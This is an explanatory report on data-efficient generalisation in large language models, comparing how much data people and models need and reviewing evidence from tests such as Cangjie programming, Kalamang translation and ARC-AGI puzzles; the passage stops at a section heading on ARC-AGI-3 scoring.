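# Data-efficient generalisation in large language models and when it might arrive

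## What does data-efficient generalisation mean?

Data-efficient generalisation is learning from a small dataset in a way that carries over to cases the dataset does not contain. People do it routinely. A new bookkeeper who has watched a colleague close the accounts for two or three months can usually close the next month's, though the invoices are different. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, do it less reliably, and they needed far more text than anyone could read to reach their present ability. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words and word fragments by adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. The difference matters most where little material exists, such as for a language with few written texts, a company's internal software or a year-old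 research field.

### How a language model learns

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and predicts, on average a little shorter than an English word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are internal numbers set during training. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths so that the model does better.

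Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and its weights are adjusted slightly after the predictions. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as legal documents or examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also changes the weights, but the model trains on its own attempts. It writes many solutions to a task, a program checks each one, for example by running tests on code, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Dwarkesh Podcast compares this to manufacturing data, since computing power produces the attempts and the checker picks out the good ones. The model must already have some chance of producing a right answer, or the checker will have nothing to pick out. A single task may take hundreds or thousands of attempts.

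In-context learning means that a model adapts to material a user puts in the prompt, such as instructions, worked examples or a whole manual, without any change to its weights. The adaptation lasts only while the material is in the prompt.

To see how well training has gone, researchers usually measure held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. They hold this text out because a model can lower its error on the training text just by memorising it. Lower loss is better. In the usual units, a loss of 3.4 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in thirty, on a geometric average.

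### Counting the data

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers compare two methods with a data-efficiency multiplier, which is the amount of data the baseline method needs to reach a given result divided by the amount the new method needs. If method A needs 1 billion tokens to reach a loss that method B reaches with 200 million, B's multiplier over A is 5.

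Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, estimate the multiplier from a scaling law, which avoids retraining method A until it matches B's loss. They train a reference method on several dataset sizes, fit a curve to the resulting losses, and use it to find N(ℓ), the number of tokens the reference method needs to reach loss ℓ. If an old and a new method train on the same data and end at losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the new method's multiplier is N(ℓ₂)/N(ℓ₁). Their experiments used small models and 4 million tokens from a target field such as mathematics or code. Mixing ordinary web text back in during fine-tuning gave a multiplier of up to 1.87, so in the best case plain fine-tuning would have needed about 7.5 million target tokens to do as well.

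The multiplier means little without its baseline. For the mathematics data, Kotha and Liang found that cutting the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) only in the last tenth of training gave a multiplier of 28.47 over cutting it gradually throughout. The recipe with that improved schedule had a multiplier of 6.37 over their standard fine-tuning set-up. A large multiplier may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

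The multiplier also depends on the choice of test. *q0* (2026), which uses a budget of 100 million training tokens, computes multipliers from loss and from accuracy on three sets of science and common-sense questions. Based on average accuracy, the multiplier is about 12.2 for its baseline and 16.0 for its best variant. The corresponding accuracies are roughly 64.4% and 66.0%, a useful but small improvement. The reference curve is nearly flat in that region, so a small change in accuracy produces a large change in the multiplier.

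### Three places where a model can learn

A model can use data well or badly in pretraining, in later changes to its weights, and in the prompt. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has to learn everything it knows about language from the data. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a model that already knows a great deal, and this prior (what a learner brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data) can let it learn a lot from a few thousand examples. In-context learning, which uses the data in the prompt, draws on the same prior. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges in-context learning to be much more data-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, but to have some large weaknesses.

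The three can differ widely, as tests in an unfamiliar programming language show. Cangjie is a general-purpose language that Huawei first released in June 2024, and little public code is written in it. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 155 short programming problems in Cangjie.

| Source of the Cangjie knowledge | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
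| Pretraining alone | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% |
| | Qwen3-Max | 8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Further training on Cangjie code | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35% |
| Documentation and a compiler, during the task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% |
| | Qwen3-Max | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% |

The fine-tuned model is far smaller than the others, so its 35% doesn't fairly show what fine-tuning can do, but the comparison within each large model is fair. DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned almost no usable Cangjie from pretraining, yet without any change to its weights, it solved most of the problems once it could search the manual and try things out.

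Much of the models' success depended on being able to run code. When Shen and colleagues took away the tools for doing so, Qwen3-Max fell from 74% to 54%. The difference is larger in esoteric languages, which their designers made awkward on purpose. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the full documentation of Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, and the model solved 2.5% of 80 problems. Three worked examples did not help. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same model a long working session with files and an interpreter, and it solved 98.8%. It often did this by writing Python programs that printed Brainfuck; when it had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29 of the 80 (36%). "Learning in the prompt" therefore covers both reading a manual once and practising at length,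 and a model that learns little from the manual can still do very well with practice.

Fine-tuning sometimes outperforms in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by formal grammars, and fine-tuning did better when the test used the same grammar the models had been taught.

### Memorising a dataset and learning from it

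A model can learn everything in a small dataset and still fail to generalise from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training ("Daphne Barrington" is the director of a certain film). The model was then given the description and had to choose the right name from four. It scored near zero, worse than guessing, because it kept choosing names that had appeared at the end of sentences in training. When the same dataset was put in the prompt instead, the model was almost always right.

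Lampinen and colleagues also found, however, that models got some reversals right with fine-tuning alone in a second, richer dataset, where the invented facts supported one another as facts about real animals do. In-context learning barely helped with categories for which the data gave only one fact.

Held-out loss detects the simplest kind of memorising. If a standard model trains on the same small corpus too many times, its error on the training text keeps falling while its error on held-out text starts to rise. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes this pattern as memorisation rather than generalisation. But held-out text normally comes from the same source as the training text, so a method can achieve a good multiplier on similar text and still fail when a question is reversed.

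### Compute and permanence

Data efficiency is also different from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs. Improving one often worsens the other. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. Its best recipe trains several large models on the same text and averages their predictions. The paper estimates that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it, though that figure is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. This approach uses compute very inefficiently, but it could still be sensible because, by the figures the paper cites, pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows by 3%.

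Continual learning is a separate ability: it means learning after deployment, with lasting effect and without losing earlier knowledge. The Cangjie experiment involved no continual learning. Each problem began with only the question, so the model lost whatever it had worked out about the syntax on the previous problem and had to look it up again. Conversely, a company could retrain a model every night on millions of new records, and the model would be learning continually but using data very inefficiently.

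### One weakness or several

Some writers nevertheless treat poor data efficiency and poor generalisation as a single fault. Forethought defines the first as needing much more data than a human to learn a skill, and the second as learning things that transfer less well to new situations, but uses one name for both because either one leaves a model weak wherever data is scarce. The two are plausibly linked, because if each example teaches a model only about very similar cases, the training set has to contain examples of nearly everything. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, interviewed in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, considers generalisation the underlying problem and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

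Lumping the two together seems reasonable for predicting where models will struggle, but it is a mistake for measurement. The celebrity experiment shows this, because the model learned its sentences but could not use them in reverse.

Forethought distinguishes how well a trained network transfers to new tasks from how widely its learning algorithm can be applied. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, also mastered Go when it trained on Go. Poor transfer by a trained network is therefore weak evidence about how widely its learning algorithm would work.

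Other writers distrust the term "sample efficiency". One complaint is that it groups together abilities that may have little in common, such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from two examples, and settling into a new job. Another is that people often do things nobody has done before, and it is unclear what sample efficiency would mean when they had no samples. The usual reply is that one can still give a person and a model the same material and compare what each learns from it, at least when the task requires learning. A further concern is that a few examples in a prompt may only bring out an ability the model already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. These are good reasons not to expect a single score to settle the matter, but people and models can still be compared if the material is new to both.

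### A working definition

In the rest of this report, a model shows data-efficient generalisation in a subject it has not already mastered if a small dataset is enough for it to handle a broad range of cases that the dataset does not contain. A small dataset is roughly as much material as a capable person would study for the same purpose.

The definition lets the model use everything it gained from pretraining. The learning can happen in the weights or in the prompt, take any amount of compute, and be temporary or lasting. Practice material that the model writes for itself counts as compute, not data. Forethought counts it the same way, arguing that what matters is how much real-world data a system needs to learn a job. Compiler feedback is harder to classify, because it is easy to get but gives the model new information.

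"Small", "new" and "broad" are all matters of degree, so data-efficient generalisation could be a new stage of capability or only more of what models already do. How near it is may depend on whether the model learns through changes to its weights or from its prompt. There is no agreed test for it, so it is also unclear how anyone could know that it had arrived or predict when it will.

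## How much less data do people need than language models?

Leading language models train on tens of thousands to a million times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. This ratio is hard to interpret because people also see and touch things, start life with a brain shaped by evolution, and can draw on years of experience when learning to drive or play a new game.

### Counting the words

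Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, bases his figure of 200 million words by adulthood on a rate of 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours.

Another common figure is 100 million words by age 12 or 13, which is somewhat high. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, puts children's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year. Twelve years at the top rate would come to 84 million. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. Both papers take their rates from the same 2017 study, so their estimates are not independent.

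*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the training set sizes of several open language models. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

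Dividing 15 trillion by 100 million gives 150,000, and dividing 40 trillion by the same number gives 400,000. Patel's "close to a million fold" holds only for a model near the top of his range, since 200 trillion divided by 200 million is a million. Converting tokens to words would lower these ratios slightly. The LessWrong post describes the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, but its own figures of 100 million words and tens of trillions of tokens give at least 100,000-fold.

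Published ratios vary partly because people differ in how much language they take in. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank gives rough bounds. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and one who also reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million words by age 20. A child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20 without any reading. Children at both extremes learn to speak and can pick up the rules of a new board game.

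The other reason is that training sets have grown. Frank's 2023 estimate of three to five orders of magnitude used GPT-3, with 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with about a trillion. In the abstract of a talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) estimated the gap as at least three or four orders of magnitude and sometimes as many as six. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 5 million words a year, that would be 460 billion words, which is close to the size of GPT-3's training set but far smaller than a current one.

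### Giving both the same words

None of these ratios is a data-efficiency multiplier, because the child and the model end up with different abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no twelve-year-old can do. Frank also pointed out in a 2023 article that researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of support. He expected a gap to remain under fairer testing, since adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models despite having encountered far less language. That argument is weaker for today's strongest models, whose breadth of knowledge no single adult matches.

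A fairer comparison gives models the amount and kind of language that children get. Frank (2026) made this comparison for vocabulary in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a word are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the child's ability and δ is the word's difficulty. Ability rises as κ times the logarithm of age, so the odds are proportional to age to the power κ.

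If κ is 1, every word a child hears counts the same, so doubling the child's age roughly doubles both the words heard and the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At those values, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by well over a thousand. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

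Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ stayed close to 1. More text helped, but the models got no better at learning from it.

This is some of the best evidence that children and language models learn differently. A child's memory and speed of processing also improve with age, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Frank's data are parents' reports, and he fitted curves to them instead of changing what children heard. The GPT-2 models also started from random weights, so we can infer little from the result about how fast a fully trained model picks up a new word.

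*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of the language around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text did, possibly because transcripts leave out what the child was looking at when someone spoke.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects evidence on the other side, from narrow comparisons in which neural networks seem to learn about as well from small amounts of data as people or animals do. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their visual abilities with those of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Gwern finds it puzzling that pretraining takes so much data if networks are so efficient in narrow tests.

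### Do sights and sounds count as data?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that children get at least as much data as models once you count vision. The LessWrong post goes through a calculation from his 2024 lecture slides. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years, deliver about 1.15 petabytes. That is 57 times the 20 terabytes of text he compared it with. In an interview covered in IT之家's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he used a tenth of that rate, which gives about 100 terabytes for a four-year-old's vision, roughly the same as his figure for a large text corpus.

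The LessWrong post also lowers the rate from 80 bits a second per fibre to about 10, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, and corrects for the two eyes seeing mostly the same scene. By this estimate, a child receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes by age 12. That is about 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits per token.

Patel's estimate is very different. He puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean that the models take in hundreds or thousands of times more data than a person does. He doesn't show the calculation, but 100 billion tokens is about 260 for each waking second.

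The two estimates differ so much because most of what reaches the eye is repetition. At the LessWrong post's rate, an hour at a desk sends about 5 gigabytes along the optic nerves, nearly all of it repeated views of the same desk. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses raw sensory bitrates as meaningless for this reason, and notes that a few hundred or a thousand tokens can capture what matters in an image. The LessWrong post allows for some compression in the retina but not for the redundancy of seeing similar things for years, so its factor of 15 is probably much too favourable to the child.

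People who cannot see are a more direct test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the LessWrong post, recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he says he didn't check the figure. Yet he describes people born blind or deafblind as "basically just as smart and competent" except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in well under 200 million words. Gwern writes in his essay that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Byrnes also argues that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the images that leading models train on.

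The argument from blindness is strong evidence against the idea that people learn well because they take in so much sensory data, but weaker evidence against the idea that a small amount of the right experience can help a lot. A blind child still holds the cup while someone says "cup", and can ask for it and get it. Frank's 2023 article lists this kind of grounding, along with the social and interactive way children encounter language, among the possible explanations of the gap.

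So far, attempts to give models similar advantages have had little success. Gwern reports that adding images to training has done little to change how quickly models improve with more data, and that training on robotics data has not helped with other tasks. Starting with easier material doesn't seem to explain children's advantage either. Frank notes that parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and that putting simpler text first does not improve language models. Children can also choose what to learn about, which in theory could greatly reduce the data they need, but Gwern points out that they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

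### What could evolution have supplied?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which some people count as the human equivalent of pretraining. On that view, it is unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random weights.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome actually fits into 750 megabytes, since it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. This smaller figure strengthens his argument, as does the fact that only part of the genome concerns the brain.

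This rules out inherited weights on the scale of a language model's, but evolution could have supplied something much more compact. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. Frank's 2023 article mentions the hypothesis that infants have some innate knowledge of objects, agents and events. The LessWrong post considers inborn drives such as hunger and curiosity, which could direct a child towards useful experience.

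Curiosity has helped machines in a similar way. Agent57, a game-playing system that got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games it was tested on. These included *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points and where earlier systems made little progress.

The ratio of a model's training data to a person's leaves out evolution, because nobody knows how to convert an inherited drive into a number of tokens. Evolution might account for much of the gap. But if what it supplied is compact, a better algorithm could in principle supply it too, and calling it a prior does not make the models' disadvantage any less real.

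### How much does earlier experience help?

The LessWrong post relies most on a different correction. It argues that people bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task, while the most dramatic comparisons are with networks that start with none. A person can become competitive at the strategy game *StarCraft II* in well under a year. DeepMind's system, AlphaStar, learned from about 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then played itself for some 13,300 years. But the person could already recognise a soldier and a wall, and knew that buildings stay where they are.

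Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed the game's appearance to remove one kind of clue at a time, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without instructions.

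| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading looks (enemies appear as coins, the ladder as fire) | 6.1 minutes |
| Background as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
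| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 minutes |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. General assumptions mattered more than specific knowledge. Players could manage without knowing what a key looked like, but they struggled when they couldn't tell which things were objects.

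In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

To check that the altered games were not simply harder to see, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent's performance. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar-looking things no longer behaved alike, probably because image networks of its kind are built to treat similar-looking things alike.

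An elevenfold slowdown shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but people still needed far less practice than the agent. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, and about 6,500 after Dubey and colleagues changed its textures. The agent needed about 4 million with either set of textures, so the change cut the human advantage from a factor of roughly 1,300 to roughly 600. The larger game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, but people finished it even with every visual clue hidden.

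Those people still had the advantage of knowing that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. No experiment can remove everything a person knows, so this method can't show how fast people would learn from nothing. The agent was also a 2018 system that began with no knowledge, whereas current language models have been trained on many descriptions of keys and doors.

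Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and ended the game without finding the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The learner driver

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies have spent years and billions of miles developing self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, according to the LessWrong post, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla, or about 330,000 and 17 million times as long as 20 hours of lessons.

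But the teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel accepts that this counts and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Tesla's fleet has 3,600 times as much experience, which is within his range. Waymo's cars have only about 70 times as much on real roads, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are also a poor measure of the data needed, since a fleet keeps driving even when more miles would do little to improve its software.

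Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare thirty hours of lessons with everything Waymo has collected. But he argues that no existing general learning algorithm could become a competent driver after thirty hours in a car, even if it had first spent the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he thinks, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The brain can therefore do something that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

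The post's author replied that part of the problem is hardware. The network that steers a Tesla has to run on a computer in the car with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a small network needs more data than a large one. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is hundreds of times longer than a course of driving lessons but much shorter than a teenager's life, so whether this would match human data efficiency depends on which we compare it with. The estimate is also a guess about a system that nobody has built, and the author accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. So Byrnes's point stands for now, though it doesn't show how hard the missing ideas will be to find.

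The two also disagree about practice that happens inside the learner. The game-playing system AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, only those 100 would count under the usual definition of data efficiency. Byrnes would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person, because imagining chess games uses up limited waking hours that a person could spend paying attention to the world. Counting imagined games is reasonable for explaining how people learn so much in a lifetime, but it matters less to a company with plenty of computing power and few real examples.

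### The cost of each further skill

Patel's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on childhood or evolution, is that even trained models need far more teaching than an educated adult to learn a new skill. Patel says models need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person does not. If pretraining only helped a model catch up with what a person brings to a new task, a trained model should need about as little data as an educated adult to learn its next skill.

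His evidence is the training material that AI companies buy. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to produce it, including people who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic merger filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The industry that supplies these experts earns billions of dollars a year.

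This comparison matters most for data-efficient generalisation because the model keeps everything it already knows, but there is little evidence for it. Spending on experts shows how much data companies choose to use when they want a dependable product, and a company that can afford hundreds of experts has little reason to find out whether ten would be enough. The LessWrong post notes that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example or use an unfamiliar software interface after reading its documentation once.

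The Cangjie tests are also evidence against the hundred professors example, since large models did far better when given a manual and a compiler. But the tests were short exercises rather than a programmer's job, and the models retained nothing between them. Patel may be wrong about quick adaptation but still right about lasting, professional skill.

### How much of the gap is real?

The LessWrong post concludes that most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair. It attributes the rest to a few missing pieces, such as learned simulators that a model can practise in, better reuse of old data and larger networks. It also argues that developers have had little reason to use data efficiently, since getting new text was usually cheaper than learning more from text they already had.

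One reader supported the post by citing a system that learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people do. Its designers had built in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. Another reader objected that the system did not use deep learning. Its result supports the claim that good priors make learning fast, but doesn't show that neural networks can acquire such priors from only as much experience as a person gets.

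Byrnes still believes that the brain is much more data-efficient than existing neural networks, though he agrees that the comparison is subtle. He doubts that the brain is like a very large language model, because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. Patel reaches a similar conclusion by calculating that making current models larger, without limit, would reduce the data they need only about tenfold.

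Both sides reject the raw driving comparison and accept that current systems lack something people have. They disagree about whether the missing part is a modest extension of known methods or a different kind of learning algorithm. The headline ratio can't settle that, because it changes by several orders of magnitude depending on what is counted. Frank's vocabulary study and Byrnes's point about driving are better evidence that a real gap remains, but neither is a measure of its size.

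The table below shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The text figures for models are the 15 to 40 trillion tokens that the open models were trained on, and the driving figures are based on a speed of 30 miles an hour.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Model's data divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 20, little talk and no reading | 30 million | 15–40 trillion | 500,000–1.3 million |
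| Words by age 12 | 100 million | 15–40 trillion | 150,000–400,000 |
| Words by adulthood, at 2,000 an hour | 200 million | 15–40 trillion | 75,000–200,000 |
| Words by age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 15–40 trillion | 38,000–100,000 |
| All senses, at Patel's 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 billion | 15–40 trillion | 150–4,000 |
| Raw visual information by age 12, against text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | about 1/15 |
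| Driving lessons only | 20 hours | 7–330 million hours | 330,000–17 million |
| Driving lessons and 16 years of waking life | 93,000 hours | 7–330 million hours | 70–3,600 |

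## What can current models learn from a small dataset?

Current models can learn a lot from a small dataset in the prompt, including the rules of a game they have never seen and some of a language with very few written texts. They usually learn less when developers fine-tune them on the same material, unless a model first expands it into a much larger body of text. Researchers have also reported large gains from training on a few hundred examples or even a single example, but most of those gains seem to come from abilities the models already had.

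### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting several worked examples of a task in the prompt before the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made it well known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, and it improved on many tasks. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% without examples to 71.2% with them on a set of trivia questions, and from 34.2% to 80.4% on three-digit addition. But when GPT-3 had to judge whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences, it did no better than chance even with examples.

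Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning these tasks from the examples or recognising tasks it had met in pretraining. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Scores barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples had mostly elicited what the models could already do, by showing them what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take. To see whether a model can learn from its prompt, researchers need material it can't have known beforehand.

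### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea speak Kalamang, and almost nothing is written in it. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used it for a test called "Machine Translation from One Book" (MTOB). The model gets a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations, and must translate 50 new sentences in each direction. The score, chrF, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with the correct one.

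One of the researchers learned Kalamang from the same materials and scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang and 51.6 into English. The best model at the time, Claude 2, scored 45.8 and 44.7. On its *Llama 4* page, Meta later reported that Llama 4 Maverick scored 54.0 and 46.4 with half the book in its prompt, and 50.8 and 46.7 with the whole book. It came close to the human learner, but the second half of the book didn't help it.

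In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of the book a model uses. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of the grammar, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a stricter version of the score that accounts for word order, so their figures are not comparable with Meta's.

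| Kalamang material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, a word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

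The model clearly learned something, since its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 11.0 to as much as 43.7, but it learned mainly from the example sentences. The whole book beat the plain examples by 3.6 points in this direction, but most of that advantage disappeared when Aycock and colleagues used sentence pairs with word-by-word annotations, which scored 33.7. A prompt of only 800 tokens of example sentences scored 38.9, higher than the whole book.

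A person who has read that verbs come last in a language can apply the rule to any sentence, so a model that needs to see similar sentences has learned something narrower. Aycock and colleagues also tested two tasks where grammar should matter more. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, and a short list of the language's grammatical features helped more than the whole book, by up to 8 percentage points. In the other, it had to label the grammatical role of each part of a word, and the example sentences again helped more than the book.

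All of these results warrant caution. The original test sets are small, and their sentences are short and easy. The grammar was written for linguists, not learners. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024. Current models reason at length before answering and may make better use of explanations. The Cangjie results suggest that current models can use a manual, although a programming manual also contains many examples.

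*Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, describes a follow-up on 16 languages in which dictionary entries and a full grammar gave "almost usable translations" for some of the least documented ones. Researchers have since tried training models to use such material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which the prompts contained the nearest dictionary entries, a relevant passage of grammar and an instruction to reason through the translation step by step.

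### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

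ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. The paper also reports that ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. Claude Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

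The foundation doubts that these scores show pure learning from a few examples. A developer can use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then closely resemble the training data. The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that ARC-AGI data had entered training. ARC-AGI files record colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test.

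### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

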